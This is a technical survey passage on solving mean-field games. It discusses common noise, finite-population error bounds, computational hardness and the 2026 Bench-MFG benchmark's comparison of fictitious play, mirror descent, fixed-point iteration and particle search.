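The crowd's predictability depends on each agent's randomness being independent. If everyone on the beach tosses their own coin, almost exactly half get heads, but if one coin decides for everyone, the population is all heads or all tails, however large it is. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* notes that in cooperative models, too, shared randomness keeps agents correlated even in the limit of infinitely many agents.

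Perrin and colleagues tested fictitious play with such a shock. Halfway through a 30-step game, the bar closes with probability one half. In the solution, people start moving away from the bar before they know whether it will close. They then spread out evenly along the beach if the bar closes and return to it if it stays open.

A policy now has to depend on both the time and the shocks so far. Perolat and colleagues treated each history of shocks as a separate set of states, so their table had to cover 1,365 combinations of jumps for each position and step. A network can instead take the history as an input.

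Wu, Lauriere and colleagues (2025) do this with a version of D-MOMD in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*. Their network also takes the current population distribution as input, so that one policy can work from many starting distributions. A policy that is in equilibrium from every starting distribution is called a master policy. They train on several starting distributions at once. They empty the replay buffer at the start of each round because the Munchausen term already carries information from past rounds.

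The table gives exploitability on test distributions after 200 rounds of training, in games without shared shocks. "Blind" methods do not see the population.

| Game | Fictitious play, blind | Fictitious play, sees population | D-MOMD, blind | Wu and colleagues' method, blind | Wu and colleagues' full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 135.3 | 84.8 | 175.9 | 163.4 | 78.2 |
| Four rooms | 146.5 | 72.7 | 166.8 | 159.7 | 60.0 |
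| Beach bar | 83.2 | 40.1 | 80.8 | 61.7 | 22.1 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0 | 22.8 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 |

In the first three games, both fictitious play and mirror descent did better when the policy took the population as an input. The linear-quadratic game was the exception, and Wu and colleagues explain that its equilibrium policy hardly depends on the population. The methods without that input reached 0 there, while the two with it did worse, and their networks had to learn to ignore an input the policy hardly needed.

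Even the best exploitability figures are not close to zero. In the one-room game, agents avoid crowds on an 11 by 11 grid, and an agent in an evenly spread population earns about 4.8 per step, so an exploitability of 78 is about 16 steps of that reward. The logarithm in the reward may exaggerate the problem. A square holding a millionth of the population gives a reward of 13.8, so a few nearly empty squares can make deviating very attractive.

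Wu and colleagues' tests with shared shocks were narrower, because each game had only two possible histories. On a beach with 11 places, the bar either closes or stays open, and in the linear-quadratic game one of two fixed sequences of shocks pushes the population left or right. They report that their method converged faster than the fictitious-play version, but they give exploitability for these games only as curves. Games with hundreds of possible histories, like Perolat and colleagues' moving target, would be a much harder test of whether a network can generalise across shocks.

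### What a finite population loses

Real populations are finite, so the predicted distribution is always slightly wrong. Suppose each of N agents is independently in some state with probability one half. The actual share in that state typically differs from one half by 0.5/√N, which is 0.16 for 10 agents, 0.05 for 100 and 0.005 for 10,000. On the beach, an error at a spot holding half the agents changes the reward by about twice the error, or roughly 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01 for these population sizes.

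Yardim, Cayci and He (2025) prove in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* that when N agents play a mean-field equilibrium in a one-step game, each can gain at most a constant times 1/√N by changing strategy alone. One of their examples is the Tor network, where 2 to 3 million users each choose an entry point, so the gain should be tiny.

They also study independent learners who see only their own payoffs. In monotone games, their bound on exploitability after T rounds is roughly

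N^(3/4) / √T + N^(−1/4)

As the population grows, the second term falls but the first rises. With 10,000 agents and a constant of 1, reducing each term to 0.1 would take 100 million rounds. A larger population makes the mean-field approximation more accurate but can also make it harder for agents to learn on their own.

In longer games, the errors can grow. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, measure this with a number L, the largest factor by which one step of the game can multiply the difference between two distributions. If all agents play the mean-field equilibrium for H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, then the most one agent can gain by deviating is at most of the order of

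H² (1 − L^H) / ( (1 − L) √N )

or H³/√N when L = 1. The next table shows how many agents it takes to bring this bound down to 1, if the constant is also 1.

| L | Steps | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 million |
| 2 | 10 | about 10 billion |
| 2 | 20 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |

These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may be much smaller. In Laurière and colleagues' epidemic game, for example, a small difference in the number of infected people can grow by a factor of 1.51 per step while infection is rare and everyone goes out, which would compound to a factor of nearly a billion over 50 steps. But if everyone kept going out, the infected share would settle at about 63 percent, and near that level each step roughly halves any difference.

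Some games are as bad as the bound suggests. Yardim and colleagues construct one with six states and two actions, in which agents return to either the left or the right side every second step. If one side has slightly more than half the agents, its lead grows fivefold each time they return. The infinite population stays evenly split forever, but a finite one doesn't. The table shows the error in one side's share of the agents, starting from the typical fluctuation and ignoring later randomness. An error of 0.5 means everyone is on the same side.

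| Agents | At the start | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 |

Once all the agents are on one side, the equilibrium policy is wrong for their situation, and they lose reward at every later step. Yardim and colleagues prove that the possible gain from deviating grows in proportion to H unless there are at least on the order of 2^H agents. They also note that a different policy would do well in this finite game over a long horizon. The failure therefore comes from using the policy derived from the infinite limit.

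They prove a similar result for games that go on forever with a discount factor γ. If no step can increase the difference between two distributions, the error is at most on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ √N), and cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many agents. Without that condition, the error can shrink as slowly as N^(−log₂(1/γ)). For γ = 0.9 the exponent is about −0.15, so cutting the error tenfold takes almost 4 million times as many agents.

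The exponential lower bound does not apply when transition probabilities do not depend on the population, because L is then 1. This is true of all of Perolat and colleagues' games, including the largest. In traffic, a crowded road slows everyone on it, so the population does affect how agents move. Whether small differences grow or fade depends on the road network.

### How hard equilibria are to find

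Replacing many agents with one typical agent does not always make an equilibrium easier to compute. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of a mean-field game is in general PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient method for the complete ones, and an efficient method for any of those would solve every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is also PPAD-complete.

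The result holds even for two-step games in which the population does not affect movement. In infinite-horizon games, finding a distribution that stays the same under one fixed policy can be PPAD-complete, even without requiring the policy to be a best response.

One of their proofs turns any two-player game into a mean-field game. Half the population starts in one place and chooses rows, and the other half starts in another place and chooses columns. In the second step, each agent earns the average payoff of its row or column against the choices of the other half. At an equilibrium, the shares of agents choosing each row and column are the probabilities of a Nash equilibrium in the two-player game. The rewards are linear functions of the distribution, and for this linear case the proof does not rule out a method that is fast when only moderate accuracy is needed.

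The same construction connects monotonicity to two-player games in which fictitious play converges. If the two-player game is zero-sum, whatever the row-choosers gain from a change, the column-choosers lose, so the sum in the monotonicity condition is zero for any two distributions. The condition therefore holds, and fictitious play converges. Shapley's game is not zero-sum, and when a population plays it in this way, fictitious play repeats the two-player calculation round by round, with the same cycle of ever longer runs.

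## A 2026 benchmark of mean-field games

Most evidence on solving mean-field games comes from papers that introduce a method and test it on a few games the researchers chose. *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026), first posted in February, compares eight algorithms on one shared collection of games.

All the games have finitely many states and are stationary, meaning that policies don't depend on time and the population's distribution doesn't change. The games never end, and an agent's total reward is the discounted sum of its rewards. Exploitability figures are unscaled gains in this sum. The algorithms are given the rules of each game, so they calculate best responses instead of learning them from play.

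### How agents affect one another

| Effect of other agents | Example | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Move forward | Agents on a line of seven places earn more the further along they are |
| Too weak to change anyone's best choice (contractive) | Coordination game | Agents pay a little for company in one of two places and a lot for switching |
| Crowds put agents off (monotone) | Beach bar | Agents want to be near a bar but away from others |
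| One function captures all incentives (potential) | Four rooms | Agents on a grid with inner walls earn −ln(share on their own square) |
| Cyclic | Rock-paper-scissors | Agents earn the share they beat minus the share that beats them |
| Others change how an agent moves (dynamics-coupled) | Epidemic | The risk of infection grows with the share already infected |

In contractive games, the best-response map is a contraction, so even the simplest algorithm must converge. Magnino and colleagues prove that this class is nearly empty. When a best response is unique, it is deterministic, and a game with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies. A best response that changes continuously with the population can't jump between these policies, so it must be the same for every population. In the coordination game, the crowding penalty is at most α per step, so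 avoiding it forever gains a player at most α/(1 − γ). If the penalty for moving is larger than that, every player stays put whatever the others do.

The classes overlap. A game of the kind used here has a potential if extra agents at place y change the reward at place x exactly as much as extra agents at x change the reward at y. The beach bar game has a potential because its crowding penalty depends only on an agent's own place. Rock-paper-scissors has none, because more rocks help paper while more papers hurt rock, but it still meets the monotonicity condition, with a sum of exactly zero.

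The epidemic game shows why it is awkward when the population affects how agents move between states. A healthy agent chooses how active to be and earns a reward of up to 1 per step for activity. At full activity, its chance of infection is half the infected share of the population. An infected agent loses 5 per step and recovers with probability 0.1, so an infection lasts ten steps on average. If everybody were fully active, 80 percent of the population would be infected. Ignoring discounting, an infection leaves an agent about 40 worse off than staying at home, so activity is worthwhile only while less than 5 percent are infected. An algorithm that changes the population's behaviour therefore also changes each agent's chance of infection.

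### Random games

Handmade games may happen to suit one method, so Magnino and colleagues also generated random ones, which they call MF-Garnets after an older procedure for generating random single-agent problems. Each game has random rewards and transition probabilities, and random coefficients that determine how the population changes both.

The population's effect on transition probabilities can be additive or multiplicative. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A multiplicative effect might scale these probabilities by 1.2 and 0.4, giving 0.6 and 0.2, which the program rescales to 0.75 and 0.25. An additive effect can also make it possible to reach a state that the action could not otherwise lead to.

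The table gives the mean exploitability over ten random games of each type, plus or minus the standard deviation. The first letter shows whether the effect on movement is additive (A) or multiplicative (M), and the second letter shows the same for the effect on rewards.

| Method | 5 states, 5 actions (A/M) | 5 states, 5 actions (M/M) | 25 states, 10 actions (A/A) | 25 states, 10 actions (M/A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
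| Fixed-point iteration | 1.65 ± 3.30 | 0.073 ± 0.219 | 0.0010 ± 0.0017 | 0.0002 ± 0.0006 |
| Damped fixed-point iteration | 1.45 ± 2.85 | 0.040 ± 0.119 | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | 0.00003 ± 0.0001 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 ± 1.65 | 0.012 ± 0.024 | 0.0026 ± 0.0036 | 0.0003 ± 0.0007 |
| Mirror descent | 2.31 ± 3.08 | 1.01 ± 0.43 | 1.44 ± 0.39 | 1.47 ± 0.45 |
| Particle search | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.18 ± 0.24 | 3.86 ± 1.90 | 4.02 ± 2.16 |

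In fixed-point iteration, the whole population adopts the best response to its latest distribution. This method never converged in the two-spot beach game. The damped version moves the distribution only part of the way towards the new one each round. Particle search starts with many random complete policies and moves each one towards the best policy it has found and the best that any of them has found. It requires only a way to calculate exploitability, not a theory of the game.

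### One bad game in ten

Both fixed-point methods must have solved nine of the ten M/M games essentially perfectly and failed on the tenth, where exploitability was about 0.73 for the plain version and 0.40 for the damped one. We can infer this because the standard deviation of each method's exploitability is almost exactly three times its mean. That is the largest ratio possible for ten non-negative numbers, and it occurs only when nine of them are zero.

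Fictitious play's mean exploitability of 0.62 in the A/M games also comes mostly from one large failure. The mean and spread imply that a single game had an exploitability of at least 5, which accounts for 80 percent of the total. Particle search has a lower mean in these games because it had no such failure, and its mean and spread imply that its worst result was below 1. A user who wants an exact answer in most games might still prefer fictitious play.

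Plain fixed-point iteration did so well partly because these random games rarely require agents to randomise. According to Magnino and colleagues' pseudocode, both fixed-point methods return the latest best response, which is deterministic, so they can only find equilibria in deterministic policies. Neither could therefore return the right policy on the two-spot beach, where 73.1 percent of agents should go to the bar.

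The larger random games may also be easier, because the population's effect on a reward is an average of random coefficients over all states, which varies less as the number of states grows. If the coefficients have a standard deviation of 1 and the population is evenly spread, the effect has a standard deviation of about 0.45 with 5 states, 0.2 with 25 and 0.05 with 400. With enough states, each agent faces something close to an ordinary single-agent problem. Magnino and colleagues advise researchers to run fixed-point iteration first on any new test game, because a game it solves in a few rounds doesn't need a more complex method.

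### Mirror descent's two reputations

Magnino and colleagues found that mirror descent typically reached the lowest exploitability on the handmade games, especially the cyclic ones, but needed careful tuning. On the random games, it was among the weakest methods in every column of the results table. In the larger random games, its exploitability was over 400 times that of fictitious play.

This only partly contradicts mirror descent's earlier record. Perolat and colleagues also used random games, with up to 20,000 states, and mirror descent with a good step size consistently beat fictitious play. But their games were all monotone, because the reward included −ln(share of agents in the same state) and the population had no effect on movement. MF-Garnets have random crowd effects, which need not discourage crowding.

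That difference probably doesn't explain the failures in the 25-state games, because fixed-point iteration nearly solved them. Overly small steps are a more likely cause. With a step size of 0.01 and two actions whose values differ by 0.1, the odds of choosing the worse action after 1,000 rounds are still 0.37 to 1. This would leave a moderate error in nearly every game, as in the table. Boltzmann policy iteration, which applies the Boltzmann rule to the current policy's Q-values, had a similar error of about 0.94 in both sets of larger games.

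*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) is a useful check because its games have a fixed number of steps and the benchmark's don't. In one game, a crowd moves for 20 steps towards two attractions in a concert room, represented by a 15 by 15 grid. The table shows the best results reported after 1,000 rounds, measured as the unscaled amount a player could gain by switching to a best response.

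| Weight on crowding | Random pushes | Best method reported | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | Mirror descent, step size 0.1 | 0.0077 |
| 1 | half the time | Mirror descent, step size 0.1 | 0.00075 |
| 10 | never | Fictitious play with softened best responses | 0.53 |
| 10 | half the time | Fictitious play | 0.17 |

With the heavier weight on crowding, mirror descent remained highly exploitable at a step size of 0.1, while a step size of 0.01 reduced its exploitability to 0.66 without pushes and 0.48 with them. The two-spot beach shows why, since mirror descent's swings there grow if τ is below 0.5, and a crowding penalty ten times as strong would raise that threshold to 5. A step size that works well with one crowding weight can therefore fail in the same game with another.

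Fixed-point iteration, which was very successful on the random games, oscillated at high exploitability in the concert room with the lighter weight. In Guo and Laurière's epidemic game, another method outperformed both fictitious play and mirror descent. They rewrote the equilibrium conditions as a single function and minimised it with Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks. In the 50-step version, only this method reduced exploitability below one percent of its starting value in a comparable run time.

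### From 10 to 400 states

Magnino and colleagues also generated random games with 10 to 400 states, each with six actions, and ran every method on five games per size. The results at 400 states, for additive effects on movement and multiplicative effects on rewards, were as follows.

| Method | Mean exploitability | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point iteration, plain and damped | below 0.02 | 175 to 181 seconds |
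| Fictitious play | below 0.02 | 277 seconds |
| Particle search | about 5.4 | 422 seconds |

Particle search scaled badly in the reverse setting too. It searches over every entry of the policy at once, which means 25 numbers in the smallest random games, 250 in the 25-state games and 2,400 here. More particles help only a little. In the four-room game, going from 50 to 800 particles reduced exploitability from 0.99 to 0.64 but raised the run time on a CPU from 6 seconds to 67. Magnino and colleagues recommend particle search as a standard baseline, alongside fictitious play and mirror descent. That makes sense for small games, but fixed-point iteration is a much stronger baseline in larger ones.

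Perolat and colleagues solved far larger games, but only ones in which the population did not affect how agents moved between states. In an MF-Garnet, the share of agents in each state can change the probability of every move, so a game with 400 states and 6 actions needs 400 × 6 × 400 × 400, or 384 million, coefficients for movement alone. Multiplying the number of states by ten would multiply the number of these coefficients by a thousand.

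### Two beach bars

A variant of the beach game rewards crowding and has bars at places 2 and 4 on a line of places numbered 0 to 6. An agent's reward falls by 15 for each place between it and the nearest bar and rises by 60 times the share of agents in its own place. Moving lowers the reward by 0.5. The game is not monotone, and different methods reached different equilibria.

Magnino and colleagues describe two equilibria, with everyone at one bar or everyone at the other, but the reward formula allows more. Suppose there are no random pushes and the whole population stands at place 3, between the bars. Each agent earns 60 − 15 = 45 per step, and one that left for a bar alone would earn 0, so nobody leaves. The same reasoning applies to all seven places on the line, so exploitability is zero at each. Agents earn 60 each when the crowd is at either bar and 30 each when it is at either end.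 In the benchmark's version, random pushes spread the crowd out, which changes these numbers.

Low exploitability therefore doesn't show that a method found a good equilibrium, or the same one as another method. Particle search reached an exploitability of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ in this game, which is the rounding step for 32-bit floating-point numbers between 64 and 128, so it probably found an equilibrium to within rounding error.

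Fictitious play converged here too, although the monotonicity theorem doesn't apply. Magnino and colleagues call this robustness surprising. The game has a potential, and Guo and Laurière point out that in potential games, fictitious play is the same as the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 optimisation algorithm. It climbs the potential function and can stop at any of several peaks, which would explain why it converges and why the outcome depends on where it starts.

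Guo and Laurière tested how the starting point affects the outcome in another game, which has at least three equilibria. They started an optimiser 20 times near each one. Between 65 and 75 percent of runs from the closest starting points ended nearest the intended equilibrium, compared with 25 to 45 percent from the most distant ones, about the rate expected by chance.

### Exact and learned best responses

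Magnino and colleagues tested learning only on a small scale, replacing the exact best response in fictitious play with PPO and DQN. Because they did this for only one algorithm, their results don't show whether the same kind of error would affect mirror descent, which learns Q-values instead of best responses, more or less than it affects fictitious play.

Learning errors in these games can affect both the policy and the measurement of its exploitability. On the two-spot beach with an even split, an exact best response gains 0.5. A learned response that goes to the wrong spot a fifth of the time gains only 0.3, and fictitious play mixes it into the average policy. If the same response is also used to measure exploitability, the estimate is 0.3 instead of 0.5, which makes the current policy look less exploitable than it is.

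There is little other evidence on this point beyond Perrin and colleagues' finding that Q-learning slowed fictitious play. Wu and colleagues also distinguish the response a DQN learns from the true one, and they compared their versions of fictitious play and mirror descent on two exploration tasks with five random seeds each. *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* (2025), which shares three authors with the benchmark, goes beyond finite states and stationary populations. It finds best responses with deep reinforcement learning, using PPO in its largest example. Without a model of the game, it can only approximate exploitability, so its results carry the second kind of error.

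The MFAX library, from *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games*, could make such tests easier. It can update the population exactly or from samples, and it handles shared shocks and agents that see only part of the population.

### Finite populations and MF-Q

Magnino and colleagues' benchmark assumes an infinite population throughout, so its exploitability figures leave out the error that a finite population adds.

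Guo and Laurière compared run times for a finite game, in which 2 to 50 drivers choose routes through a small road network, and its mean-field version. With 50 drivers, 20 rounds of a sampled form of CFR took about 120 seconds. The same number of rounds of mirror descent on the mean-field version took 0.076 seconds, and this time hardly grew with the number of drivers. They fixed the number of rounds rather than the accuracy, and they didn't test how well the mean-field policy works in the 50-driver game.

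Li and colleagues tested finite populations of 100 to 10,000 agents. The gap between their agents' distribution and the mean-field equilibrium shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, as the theory predicts. For planning horizons between 25 and 100 steps, their method's shortfall in reward grew roughly with the square of the horizon, an effect that stationary games can't reveal. Their comparison includes MF-Q only in its offline version.

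None of these studies trains MF-Q from scratch on the same game as fictitious play or mirror descent. The benchmark's games would need some adjustment for such a comparison. In the beach bar game, for example, agents can move left, move right or stay. An MF-Q agent would see from the mean action which way the crowd is moving, but its reward depends on where the crowd is.
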